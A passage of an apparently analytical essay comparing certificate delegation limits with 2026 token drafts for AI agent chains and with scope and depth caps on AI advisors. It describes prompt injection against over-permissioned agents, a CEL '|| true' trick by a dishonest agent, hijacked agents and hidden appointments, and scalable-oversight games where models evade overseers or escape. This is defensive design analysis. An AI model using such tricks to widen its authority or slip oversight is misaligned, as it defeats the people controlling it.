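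Exceptions need manual review because automatic updates would let an attacker bypass the limits. An attacker who controlled a Turkish CA could buy a .com domain and have the CA issue a legitimate certificate for it. If the browser then automatically allowed the CA to sign for all of .com, the attacker could forge certificates for every other .com site. Kasten and colleagues therefore propose that staff vet each exception and approve only that domain, leaving the CA's general limit unchanged. They would ask new CAs, which have no signing history, what they intend to sign.

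Six months is a short time to test whether CAs keep to their habits. The scan covered 252 top-level domains. ICANN, which manages them, has since added more than a thousand, where no existing CA had any history. Every CA that sold to the general public would have triggered alarms in each new domain. The approach is much better suited to universities and banks that sign only for themselves, which made up most of the list.

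### Who has to agree

Parent CAs rarely constrain other CAs, partly because changing a constraint requires a new certificate and work on the customer's servers. A browser maker can set or change a limit without the CA's consent or any change to websites. Google released a patch within a week of discovering the Indian forgeries, and Mozilla later widened Kamu SM's limit without requiring it to replace its root.

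A vendor can add a constraint that quickly only to its own software. Chrome's limit on India CCA did not protect Internet Explorer users, and a browser that is not updated does not receive the new rule. By contrast, every verifier that supports a constraint in an intermediate's certificate applies it without a separate decision by the verifier's developer.

Browser makers also decide on these constraints alone. ANSSI persuaded Mozilla to accept a wider list, and Kamu SM confirmed its nine domains in advance, but neither could have insisted. Google chose which domains India CCA, the government's own CA, could certify in Chrome the day after India CCA reported on the breach. India CCA could not appeal to the standard, because RFC 5280 leaves the decision to trust an anchor to whoever runs the verifier.

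## Depth and scope limits in credentials for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply the same two limits to AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do. In these proposals, the chain carries permission to act, whereas an X.509 chain carries permission to vouch for names. An agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that searches a database or charges a card. It may also hand part of its task and some of its permission to another agent.

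Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, describes a person who asks an agent to arrange a car rental. That agent engages a specialised agent run by a company the person has never dealt with, and the second agent sends the request to the rental service. The rental service therefore wants proof that the permission came from the person and that neither agent gave itself more authority than it received. It also wants to check this without contacting everyone involved.

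### Narrowing a token with and without a server

Many online services handle permissions with OAuth, a system in which an authorization server issues a token that a program presents with each request. A typical token allows everything the user's account can do. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a token to check flights, but whose token also lets it buy a ticket and charge a corporate card. An attacker could exploit these extra permissions through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads.

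OAuth already lets an agent narrow a token through a 2020 standard called token exchange (RFC 8693). The agent sends its token to the authorization server and gets a narrower one back, so the server must be online and take part in every delegation. The new token can list the earlier agents, but *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) points out that the standard treats this list as history for auditors. The service that receives the token considers only the current agent and the token's main contents, and relies on the server to have checked each step.

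Token exchange resembles the Enterprise RA arrangement for website certificates, in which the CA applies a customer's limits before it signs. Token exchange suits a company that runs all the agents itself. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) also puts a server in the path and adds revocation and a consent check. A server can refuse a revoked agent immediately, which is hard to do without one.

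Other tokens let the holder narrow them alone. A macaroon, a format from 2014, carries a list of conditions and a short code computed from them with a secret key. To narrow it, the holder adds a condition and computes a new code, using the old code as the key. The next agent receives the new code but not the old one, so it can add conditions but can't remove any. The drawback is that a verifier needs the original secret key to check the code, and anyone with that key can also create new macaroons.

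Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a verifier needs only a public key. Its conditions are small logic programs, which the verifier must run. Niyikiza notes that people commonly use Biscuits as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and that the format has no built-in limit on depth.

### How Niyikiza's tokens work

Niyikiza's proposal, whose latest version dates from June 2026, adds a depth limit and ties each token to its holder's key. These are the main fields, with the nearest equivalent in X.509:

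| Field | Contents | Nearest X.509 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| cnf | the holder's public key | the subject's public key |
| authorization_details | the tools the holder may call, with limits on their arguments | name constraints |
| del_depth | the token's position in the chain, starting at 0 | none, because the verifier counts |
| del_max_depth | the highest position the chain may reach | path-length limit |
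| exp | the expiry time | end of the validity period |
| par_hash | a hash (digital fingerprint) of the token above | none |

The authorization server signs only the first token. An agent that holds a token can then make a narrower one for another agent without contacting anyone:

1. It chooses an expiry time no later than that of its own token.
2. It chooses some or all of the tools in its own token, and keeps or tightens the limits on each tool's arguments.
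3. It adds one to del_depth, and sets del_max_depth to any number from the new depth up to its own maximum.
4. It adds the hash of its own token and the other agent's public key.
5. It signs the result with its own private key.

The verifier is usually a program that stands in front of the tool. It needs the server's public key in advance, and it receives the whole chain with each request. It checks the first token's signature against the server's key and every later signature against the key in the token above. Let *d*ᵢ be the depth in token *i*, *M*ᵢ the maximum depth, *e*ᵢ the expiry time and *C*ᵢ the set of tool calls the token allows. For each token after the first, the verifier requires

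*d*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ₋₁ + 1

*d*ᵢ ≤ *M*ᵢ ≤ *M*ᵢ₋₁

*e*ᵢ ≤ *e*ᵢ₋₁

*C*ᵢ ⊆ *C*ᵢ₋₁

The verifier also compares each hash with the actual token above. If the chain passes, it checks that the last token allows this call.

Finally, the agent making the call must sign a short statement containing the tool's name, the arguments and the time. A thief who copies the tokens but not the private key can't produce this statement. A thief who also copies the statement can repeat the call for about a minute, because Niyikiza recommends accepting times up to 30 seconds off in either direction. For payments and other actions that can't be undone, the verifier must therefore remember which statements it has already accepted.

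### From the user to the tool

Suppose a user asks an assistant, the orchestrator, to arrange a rental car. The authorization server signs a token for the orchestrator with a maximum depth of 2. The orchestrator delegates the rental to a second agent, which delegates the search to a third.

| Holder | Depth | Maximum | Tools | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0 | 2 | read_calendar; search_cars; book_car for any car up to $300 | 12:00 |
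| Rental agent | 1 | 2 | search_cars; book_car for any car up to $250 | 11:30 |
| Search agent | 2 | 2 | search_cars with the city Lisbon | 11:10 |

The rental service's verifier would judge these attempts as follows:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The search agent searches for cars in Lisbon | accepted | the last token allows it |
| It searches in Porto | rejected | the city must be Lisbon |
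| It searches in Lisbon and adds a discount code | rejected | its token doesn't list that argument |
| It calls book_car | rejected | its token doesn't list that tool |
| It makes a token for a fourth agent, which searches in Lisbon | rejected | depth 3 exceeds the maximum of 2 |
| The rental agent gives another agent a token for bookings up to $400, and that agent books a car for $200 | rejected | $400 exceeds the $250 in the rental agent's token |

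Much of this follows X.509 closely, but several rules differ:

| Rule for agent tokens | Rule in X.509 | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The chain starts from a key the verifier trusts | same | yes |
| Each holder signs the next token | each CA signs the next certificate | yes |
| The depth limit can fall but never rise | same | yes |
| The last token counts towards the limit | the last certificate doesn't count | no |
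| Moving to a new key uses up a level | self-issued certificates are exempt | no |
| The set of allowed calls can only shrink | the set of allowed names can only shrink | yes |
| Claiming more than the parent has invalidates the chain | an excessive claim has no effect | no |
| Unlisted tools are forbidden | unlisted types of name are allowed | no |
| A limit the verifier doesn't understand leads to rejection | same, if the extension is critical | yes |
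| Each token fits only one parent token | a certificate fits any certificate for the same CA name and key | no |

The two depth rules look different because Niyikiza's maximum is a fixed ceiling, whereas X.509's limit is the number of levels still to come. To convert one into the other, let *r*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ be the levels left after token *i*. Since the depth rises by exactly one and the maximum can't rise,

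*r*ᵢ ≤ *r*ᵢ₋₁ − 1

so *r* falls by at least one at each step, as the counter in RFC 5280 does. In the example it runs 2, 1, 0. What differs is where the count stops. A path-length limit of 2 on a CA allows two more intermediates and then a last certificate, three in all. Niyikiza's limit of 2 allows only two more tokens.

Counting a new key as a level closes the loophole that lets a CA clone itself under its own name, but it also makes the limit tighter than it looks. If the rental agent moved its work to a new key, the token for that key would be at depth 2, and the agent could no longer use the search agent. Niyikiza advises issuers to leave margin for this.

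X.509 is more lenient about excessive claims. The entry for test.com in the earlier worked chain, for example, had no effect. With agent tokens, the same kind of mistake stops the whole task, even when the call is well within the limits. Both rules prevent an agent from gaining authority, but the stricter rule for agent tokens exposes errors much sooner.

Niyikiza also chose the opposite default from RFC 5280. I think this is the better choice for permissions to act, since an issuer can't be expected to list every tool an agent should not have. The same approach applies to arguments. A tool listed with no limits accepts any arguments, but once the token limits one argument, the verifier rejects any argument the token doesn't list. The drawback is that if a tool later gains a new argument, existing tokens that limit its arguments won't allow the new one. That would be a serious problem for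 a CA certificate that lasts for years, but much less so for a token that expires within an hour.

A CA with several certificates can easily avoid a limit written in only one of them. The hash prevents this problem for agents that hold two tokens for different tasks, because a token made from one will not pass validation under the other. The agent can still make a new token from whichever one allows more.

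### Separating the power to delegate from the power to act

Niyikiza's March version had something similar to X.509's CA flag, with one type of token for delegating and another for calling tools. A delegation token could not be used to call a tool, and changing the type required changing the key.

The separation was weak because, as long as the depth limit left room, the holder of a delegation token could sign a token of the other type for a second key of its own and then call the tools itself. The same workaround led the SPKI group to abandon the idea in the 1990s. The June version has a single type of token and only recommends that agents which plan work and agents which call tools use different keys. The holder of any token can now both delegate and call tools until the chain reaches its maximum depth.

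### Checking that one limit is narrower than another

Comparing limits on tool arguments is much harder than comparing domain names, because the arguments can be prices, file paths, search queries or anything else.

The March version allowed thirteen types of limit, including regular expressions (patterns that describe text) and conditions written in a small programming language called CEL. There was no reliable way to decide whether one regular expression was narrower than another, so a child token had to copy its parent's exactly. For CEL, a child could add a condition to its parent's with &&, which means "and". But && takes precedence over ||, which means "or". If the parent required

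`price < 300`

a dishonest agent could extend this to

`price < 300 && city == "Lisbon" || true`

which is always true. Niyikiza therefore required parentheses around the parent's condition and around each addition. The June version removed regular expressions, CEL and two other types from the core list, which leaves nine simple types. Anyone who wants to add a type has to supply a method for comparing limits that never approves a wider one.

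The simple types can still prevent an agent from narrowing a permission. Suppose the first token allows searches in any city except Porto, and the rental agent wants to limit the search agent to Lisbon. That limit is narrower, but the verifier would reject the chain because the rules don't allow a child token to replace a list of forbidden values with a single permitted one. The rental agent can only forbid more cities. The authorization server can avoid this by wrapping its exclusion in the "all" type, to which later agents may add conditions, but it has to do this in advance.

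A verifier could avoid comparing limits by testing the call against every token in the chain, much as Go's library tests a name against every CA's lists. A call would pass only if every token allowed it, so an agent would gain nothing by writing a wider limit. Niyikiza compares the limits directly so that anyone who has the chain can check it without a specific call to test, which is useful for auditors. Testing every token would be enough for a verifier that only has to accept or refuse a call, and it would need far less new code.

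### The proof that delegation adds no authority

If every token allows a subset of the calls its parent allows, then by induction

*C*ₙ ⊆ *C*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₀

and no agent, at any depth, can do anything that the first token did not allow. The mathematics is trivial. The result depends on several assumptions that are less so:

- The server that signs first tokens is honest and gives each one a sensible scope.
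- The verifier carries out every check correctly.
- Nobody has stolen an agent's private key.
- The method for comparing limits never mistakes a wider limit for a narrower one.

The last assumption is the newest part of the design, and Niyikiza has begun to test it. Alloy, a tool that tries every combination of limits up to a certain size, found no counterexample with up to 8 limits and 8 values. Another tool, Z3, is meant to cover numeric limits, and randomised tests compare the rules with the code from Tenuo, Niyikiza's company. Mistakes in rules like these usually appear in small examples, so this is good evidence for the set-based types, but it is not yet a proof for all of them.

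The second assumption worries me more because X.509 libraries took so long to enforce simpler rules. Niyikiza tells programmers to test every pairing of limit types. Nine types make 81 pairings, and the verifier must reject any that the rules don't expressly allow.

### Harm within the limits

The proof also doesn't cover what an agent does within its scope. The rental agent may book any car up to $250, and its token doesn't stop it from booking ten. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't control which permitted calls an agent makes, how often or in what order. Services have to add their own rate limits and monitoring.

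An agent in the middle of the chain can also do harm by narrowing the permissions it passes on. If an attacker took control of the rental agent, it could confine the search agent to one dishonest supplier. Every token would still be valid, because each allows less than the one above. The verifier can check that an agent passed on no more than it had, but not that it chose sensible restrictions.

Niyikiza's main security argument for a depth limit is that each level adds another agent whose choices the service must accept, and the limit caps the number of these agents. This argument is stronger than the one the SPKI group rejected, which was that a depth limit slows the spread of a permission. A depth limit still doesn't slow that spread.

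Karp's objection that a low limit pushes people to share broader credentials has had some effect on Niyikiza's draft. Niyikiza thanks Karp for reviewing it, and the June version warns that too low a limit increases the pressure to reuse broader tokens. It recommends setting the limit to the depth the task needs, plus a margin. The March version discouraged tokens that pass on exactly the same authority, as serving no purpose, but the June version accepts them as a way to change keys or start a subprocess.

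Niyikiza also cites *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, as a reason for the design. The paper argues that safe delegation between agents requires an explicit transfer of authority, responsibility and trust at each step, within a bounded scope. The tokens cover the transfer of authority and the bounded scope. They record which key signed each step, but whoever runs the system has to work out which person or company is responsible for that key.

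### Asor's version

Asor proposes a very similar token, with the same names for the depth and hash fields. Permissions are words separated by dots, such as crm.read for reading a customer database. A permission ending in an asterisk covers everything beneath it, so crm.\* covers crm.read and crm.x.y.z. It doesn't cover crmx.read, for the same reason that a constraint of example.com doesn't cover badexample.com. Asor also states explicitly that crm.\* doesn't cover crm itself, which avoids the kind of dispute that X.509 has had over leading periods.

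The depth limit is a different matter. Niyikiza's maximum is the highest position in the chain, counting from zero. Asor's is the number of tokens in the chain:

| First credential has a limit of 2 | Further credentials allowed |
|---|---|
| X.509 (path-length limit) | 3, not counting self-issued certificates |
| Niyikiza (del_max_depth) | 2 |
| Asor (del_max_depth) | 1 |

Asor's verifier would therefore reject the three-token chain in the car rental example, even if the tokens were otherwise correctly formatted. The two drafts use one field name for different limits, which is likely to cause trouble if programmers mix them up. The resulting limit could be looser or tighter than intended. For example, a user who meant to allow one more agent could end up allowing two.

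An agent may lower the maximum chain length when it makes a new token, but Asor's verification steps do not enforce the lower limit because they compare the chain's length only with the maximum in the first token. If the first token has a maximum of 5 and the second lowers it to 2, a chain of four tokens would still pass. BoringSSL had a similar fault when it skipped the limits inside self-issued certificates.

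The other gap is that Asor requires a valid signature on every token but specifies the signing key only for the first. Niyikiza requires each later token's signature to match the key in the token above it. Without that rule, someone who obtained a copy of the rental agent's token could sign a child token for their own key and use it. Asor very probably intends the same rule, since the draft relies on holders' keys to make a leaked token useless, but a programmer who followed the steps literally would leave the check out.

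Asor covers revocation, which Niyikiza leaves to other documents. Each token can point to a status list, and the verifier can check a recent copy of that list offline. A revoked token may still work until the verifier fetches a newer copy, so Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain. Asor also suggests a maximum chain depth of about 5 and leaves any limit on the number of agents per level to whoever issues the tokens.

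### Hassan's version

Hassan sends the chain in a header on each web request. Each link has permissions, an expiry time and conditions called floors. A floor might require a customer to have held an account for at least two years. A trusted party signs a yes-or-no answer, so the rental service learns that the customer qualifies without learning when the account was opened. Later links can raise a floor but can't lower or drop it.

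The verifier must check these rules at every link. Hassan describes a chain that a service checks only at the end as "a single trust decision with extra steps". Permissions must match character for character, with no wildcards or hierarchy. This makes Hassan's permission rule by far the easiest of the three to implement correctly, but a user who wants to grant access to a thousand files must list a thousand permissions or create one that covers them all.

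Under Hassan's depth limit, each verifying service sets a maximum chain length and rejects longer chains before reading their contents. A company can do something similar in X.509 by starting the path-length counter at a lower number for its own CA. Letting the service set the limit is a sensible way to protect it, since its operator knows its risks. But the user can't specify that the first agent may engage only one more, and a chain that one service accepts may be too long for the next.

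Hassan's draft does address the problem of the ten rental cars, by letting a chain carry a "write budget", a maximum number of changes for the whole chain that later links can only lower. The verifier has to keep a running count, which the other two drafts don't require for their basic checks. This requirement seems reasonable, because no verifier can distinguish the tenth booking from the first without a record of earlier calls.

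All three designs leave the parent token valid after an agent has narrowed it. The orchestrator in the example still holds a token for bookings up to $300 after it gives the rental agent one for $250. It needs that token to keep working, and CAs keep their own power in the same way. Narrowing therefore protects the user from the rental agent but not from a hijacked orchestrator. Asor and Hassan both acknowledge this problem, and Asor lists short lifetimes, tokens tied to keys, and revocation as remedies.

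### Proposals and working systems

| | Latest version | Expires | Depth limit set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | June 15, 2026 | December 17, 2026 | the issuer, and agents may lower it |
| Asor | September 2026 | March 7, 2027 | the issuer |
| Hassan | September 2026 | March 6, 2027 | each verifier |

All three are individual Internet-Drafts, so no Internet Engineering Task Force working group has adopted them. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Asor plans to converge with Niyikiza's draft, which would be a good time to settle what a limit of 2 means.

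None of this amounts to a deployed system. Token exchange is a finished standard, and macaroons and Biscuit are existing formats, but the only software Niyikiza names for the new tokens is Tenuo's reference implementation. Token size could also be an obstacle. Niyikiza puts a typical token at 1 to 4 kilobytes, and many web servers reject requests with more than 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers. Even a chain of two tokens will often be too big for a header, so Niyikiza recommends sending it in the request body.

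Neither Niyikiza nor Asor cites RFC 5280, although both drafts resemble it. Niyikiza traces the design to capability systems, a line of research on computer permissions that began in the 1960s, and Asor names SPKI as its ancestor. Both drafts use a numeric depth limit, which SPKI's designers dropped, so in that respect they are closer to X.509 than to the work they cite.

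## Limiting what AI advisors may advise on and whom they may appoint

Credentials such as Niyikiza's tokens limit what an AI agent may do. An AI system with no permissions of its own can still influence a decision by advising a person or another system that has them. X.509's two limits could in principle apply to such an advisor. A scope limit would restrict the subjects it may advise on, and a depth limit would determine whether it may appoint other advisors.

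### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised AI agent that hands decisions to a trusted mentor when it is unsure. The agent learns from rewards. It keeps a list of possible models of how the world works and gives each one a probability. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%.
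2. It finds the plan that earns the most reward in the worst case among those models.
3. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the reward if the mentor took over.
4. If that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if the share in step 1 is close enough to 100%, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of disaster, even one its designers could not describe. The proofs assume that the agent's list includes the true model of the world. For all but the simplest lists, the agent would also need far too much computing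 power.

The safety proof does not cover disasters that the mentor causes, so it is useful only if the mentor is trustworthy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) allows for a mentor who makes mistakes, but the agent then learns to avoid catastrophe only about as well as the mentor does. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with a mentor can learn to earn high reward, and need less and less help, even where some errors are permanent.

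Cohen and Hutter's mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. People may go further and give that role to an AI advisor, because humans can't answer every question that fast AI systems raise. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that avoiding deference to AI systems will become less practical as those systems improve. They expect people to defer on some tasks or in some domains well before they defer on everything. They also expect the trusted systems to build their own successors, which people would then trust. Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to AI recommendations that are more accurate than those of human experts, and warns that blind deference could let hidden errors through.

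*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy. A mentor that can appoint other advisors fits this assumption less well, because its answers may change when it brings in a new one. What the agent has learned about the mentor may then no longer hold.

### Certificate rules for advisors

The rules in this table are an inference from RFC 5280. They are not a published design for advisors.

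| Rule for certificates | Equivalent rule for advisors |
|---|---|
| Permitted subtrees | The advisor may advise only on listed subjects |
| Excluded subtrees | It may not advise on these subjects, even inside a permitted one |
| Permitted sets intersect, and excluded sets combine | An appointed advisor may cover only subjects its appointer covers, and inherits every exclusion |
| Path-length limit | A cap on how many further appointments may follow in the chain |
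| Critical extension | Whoever receives the advice rejects it if they can't interpret a limit |
| The verifier checks the chain | Whoever relies on the advice checks the limits, not the advisor |

Let *S*ᵢ be the subjects open to advisor *i*, *s*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ the subjects that its appointment permits and excludes, *k*ᵢ the number of further appointments still allowed and *c*ᵢ the cap written into its appointment. An appointment is valid only if *k*ᵢ₋₁ > 0, and then

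*S*ᵢ = (*S*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *s*ᵢ) without *x*ᵢ

*k*ᵢ = min(*k*ᵢ₋₁ − 1, *c*ᵢ)

The nearest published rules govern actions rather than advice. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) intersects an agent's permitted resources, actions and types of data at every delegation and takes the union of its forbidden combinations of actions. Limits on delegation depth can only decrease, and missing or ambiguous authority leads to refusal. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes a depth limit in which zero forbids all onward delegation, as it does in the cap here.

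Two X.509 rules should not carry over to AI advisors. X.509 leaves unlisted name types unrestricted, but nobody could list every subject an advisor should stay out of, so unlisted subjects should be forbidden. X.509 also exempts a CA that changes its key, because the organisation behind the name stays the same. A new version of an AI model may give different advice under the old name, so replacing the model should count as an appointment. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, which is that an uncorrected failure can persist from one version to the next.

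### Consulting another advisor and appointing one

An AI advisor consults another when it asks for information, judges the reply and gives its own answer. It appoints another when it accepts the other's answer without judging it. Similarly, a CA consults when it looks up a company in a public register before signing a certificate, and appoints when it signs a certificate for another CA. A path-length limit doesn't restrict consulting, and a cap on appointments shouldn't either, because advisors that can't look anything up will give worse answers.

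The distinction depends on what the advisor does with the reply. An advisor that repeats a reply it can't judge has in effect appointed the other advisor, and no check on the chain will detect this. A CA can get round a path-length limit in much the same way, by signing whatever another organisation sends it.

A partial remedy is to require the advisor's final answer to stay within its own subjects, where it should be competent to judge what others tell it. The advisor could also record whom it consulted and what they replied. A reviewer who found that the advisor's answers always matched one source would have good reason to suspect a hidden appointment.

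### A question that turns on dosage law

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant helps its pharmacists and relies on an advisor that the hospital trusts only on drug interactions. The advisor's cap on further appointments is zero. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a new prescription for an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The assistant asks whether the pharmacist may lower the warfarin dose today without calling the doctor. The answer depends on the law about who may change a prescribed dose.

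| What the advisor does | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how the antibiotic affects warfarin | yes | the subject is drug interactions |
| Asks another pharmacology model for studies, assesses them and gives its own answer | yes | this is consulting, and the answer is in scope |
| Looks up the pharmacy rules and answers that the pharmacist may lower the dose | no | the answer is about law |
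| Passes the question to a legal model and forwards its reply unchecked | no | this is an appointment, and the cap is zero |
| Answers the medical part and returns the legal part to the assistant | yes | it gives no advice on law |

Raising the cap to one wouldn't help, because the legal model could then advise only on subjects that fall under both drug interactions and dosage law, and there are none if the hospital treats the two as separate. The entry for test.com dropped out of the worked certificate chain for the same reason.

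This is a drawback of attenuation. Human experts often refer a question to someone else because it is outside their own field, but under these rules an advisor can only appoint others inside its field. The legal question has to go back to the hospital, which has authority over both subjects and can appoint a legal advisor itself.

### Subjects don't form a tree

The example assumes a clear boundary between pharmacology and law, but many subjects overlap. A program can easily check whether a host name ends in example.com, but classifying a medical question by subject can be harder. For example, deciding whether a patient with failing kidneys should take half the usual dose of two interacting drugs involves drug interactions, dosage and kidney disease.

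This causes trouble when one advisor appoints another, because somebody has to decide whether the new advisor's subjects are narrower than the first's. Ibrahim and Li write that narrowing needs a "semantic ordering" of scopes, and that each field has to supply its own. Their system can use a tree for documents, because documents belong to folders and folders belong to workspaces. Medicine has classification trees too, but the kidney question belongs on several branches.

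Checking each question against every appointment in the chain would avoid that comparison, but someone would still have to judge whether the question falls within each appointment's subject.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that research on agent permissions has not settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines while keeping the description understandable to users. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but doesn't set a limit that software can check.

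*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as files and databases. It recommends relying mainly on resource limits, because software can enforce a list of files exactly, while people and models may interpret "sensitive data" differently. A language model could translate the user's plain-language limits into formal rules for the user to check.

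Limiting an advisor's resources can indirectly narrow what it advises on. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to give each of its helpers only the tools and files it needed. In one case, an image analyst read satellite pictures, a survey analyst checked position measurements and a legal analyst read the definition of a boundary. A legal analyst that can't see the pictures is poorly equipped to advise on them. But a language model can give a legal opinion from its training without opening a file, so restricting the interaction advisor's files would not stop it from answering the question about dosage law.

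Some systems let software decide which permissions a task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that choose a token's permissions by how closely the meaning of those permissions matches the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the user's own words, because no fixed list can express a request such as moving a quarter of one bank balance to another bank. Surapani and colleagues warn that this wording can be ambiguous, and that an attacker who manipulates the prompt might obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

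Broad categories also let some harmful actions through. Muruaga simulated an attacker in full control of an agent by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded, 14 of them because the harmful action belonged to the same category as the user's task. An advisor trusted on "medicine" would have the same weakness, because that word covers most of what happens in a hospital.

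The safest arrangement is probably to restrict the form of the question. If the interaction advisor accepts only two drug names with their doses and returns one of four severity ratings, nobody can ask it the question about dosage law, and nobody has to judge whether a question is in scope. This restriction also makes the advisor much less useful for unusual cases.

An advisor should not decide whether a free-form question is within its own scope, since a faulty or hijacked advisor could declare every question in scope. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests asking a human about anything that the rules neither permit nor forbid. It also warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

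### How reliability falls with each appointment

Suppose each appointment has a 0.95 chance of being sound, meaning the new advisor is competent and honest within its scope. If the appointments are independent, the chance that all *n* are sound is 0.95ⁿ.

| Appointments in a row | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 |

The 0.95 is an illustration, not a measurement. Anyone who wanted at least a 0.9 chance would have to stop at two appointments.

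If each of three appointments has a 0.95 chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is between 0.85, when no two ever fail together, and 0.95, when they always fail together. Assuming independence gives 0.86, which is close to the worst case, so the assumption matters less here than it may seem.

The assumption that every appointment is equally reliable is more doubtful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that errors accumulate when AI systems check one another. If the chance that an appointment is sound fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.85, the chance that all three were sound would be about 0.73. The paper also argues that a checker trained on the same data as the system it checks is likely to accept the same plausible falsehoods. An advisor may therefore be worst at spotting faults in appointees that resemble it.

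### Chains of overseers

The closest quantitative work is on supervision rather than advice. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one that is trying to evade it. They had language models play four games against each other and rated each model's skill using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

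They then calculated the success rate of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the rates for its steps. The table gives the results for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

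| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | find a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is weaker than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates fell further as the final model became stronger.

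Unlike a fixed 0.95 per appointment, this model can favour longer chains, because adding steps makes each step smaller and therefore easier. In one of the paper's examples, the final model is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and both sides gain equally from ability. The paper's formula gives these results:

| Steps | Overseen model's lead at each step | Success per step | Success for the chain |
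|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 points | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best, because a third makes each step easier but not by enough to make up for the extra chance of failure. One step appears to be best when the evading model has the advantage even against an overseer of equal ability. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from ability than evaders did, so the best number of steps rose as the gap in ability widened.

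These percentages don't measure the reliability of advisors. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, using models from 2025 or earlier in simple games, and calculated the results for chains by treating the steps as independent. They acknowledge that real steps may affect one another. An advisor may also appoint a specialist no more capable than itself, so ability need not increase along a chain of advisors as it does along a chain of overseers.

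The trade-off between the number of steps and their difficulty probably applies to AI advisors too. If an advisor can judge a close colleague well but a distant specialist badly, a cap of one step could force it to make one risky appointment when two easier ones would be safer. This resembles Karp's objection that strict depth limits lead people into worse arrangements. This risk is a reason to base the cap on tests of actual appointments.

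Work from 2026 has taken other approaches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study and offers a complementary protocol with formal guarantees, for use while an AI agent carries out a series of actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on such oversight methods in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

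### Bad advice within the limits

Neither limit can detect bad advice on a permitted subject. If the interaction advisor wrongly reports that two drugs are safe together, its answer passes every check and a patient may die. Muruaga acknowledges the same gap for agents' actions.

The usual reply is that the limits still bound the harm, and Muruaga's experiments partly support this. Even with the attacker in full control of the agent, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded, and the success rate of attempts to destroy data fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. But in a separate set of tests, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed to cause harm directly still worked, because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. The limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody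 could.

The reply is convincing when the worst outcomes lie outside the advisor's scope. A hijacked drug-interaction advisor, for example, should not be able to influence the hospital's payments or the release of its records. The reply is much less convincing for drug interactions themselves, because an advisor can make fatal mistakes without leaving its permitted subject. A cap on appointments doesn't help there either. It limits how many advisors can stand between the hospital and an answer, but a single bad advisor can still cause a fatal mistake.

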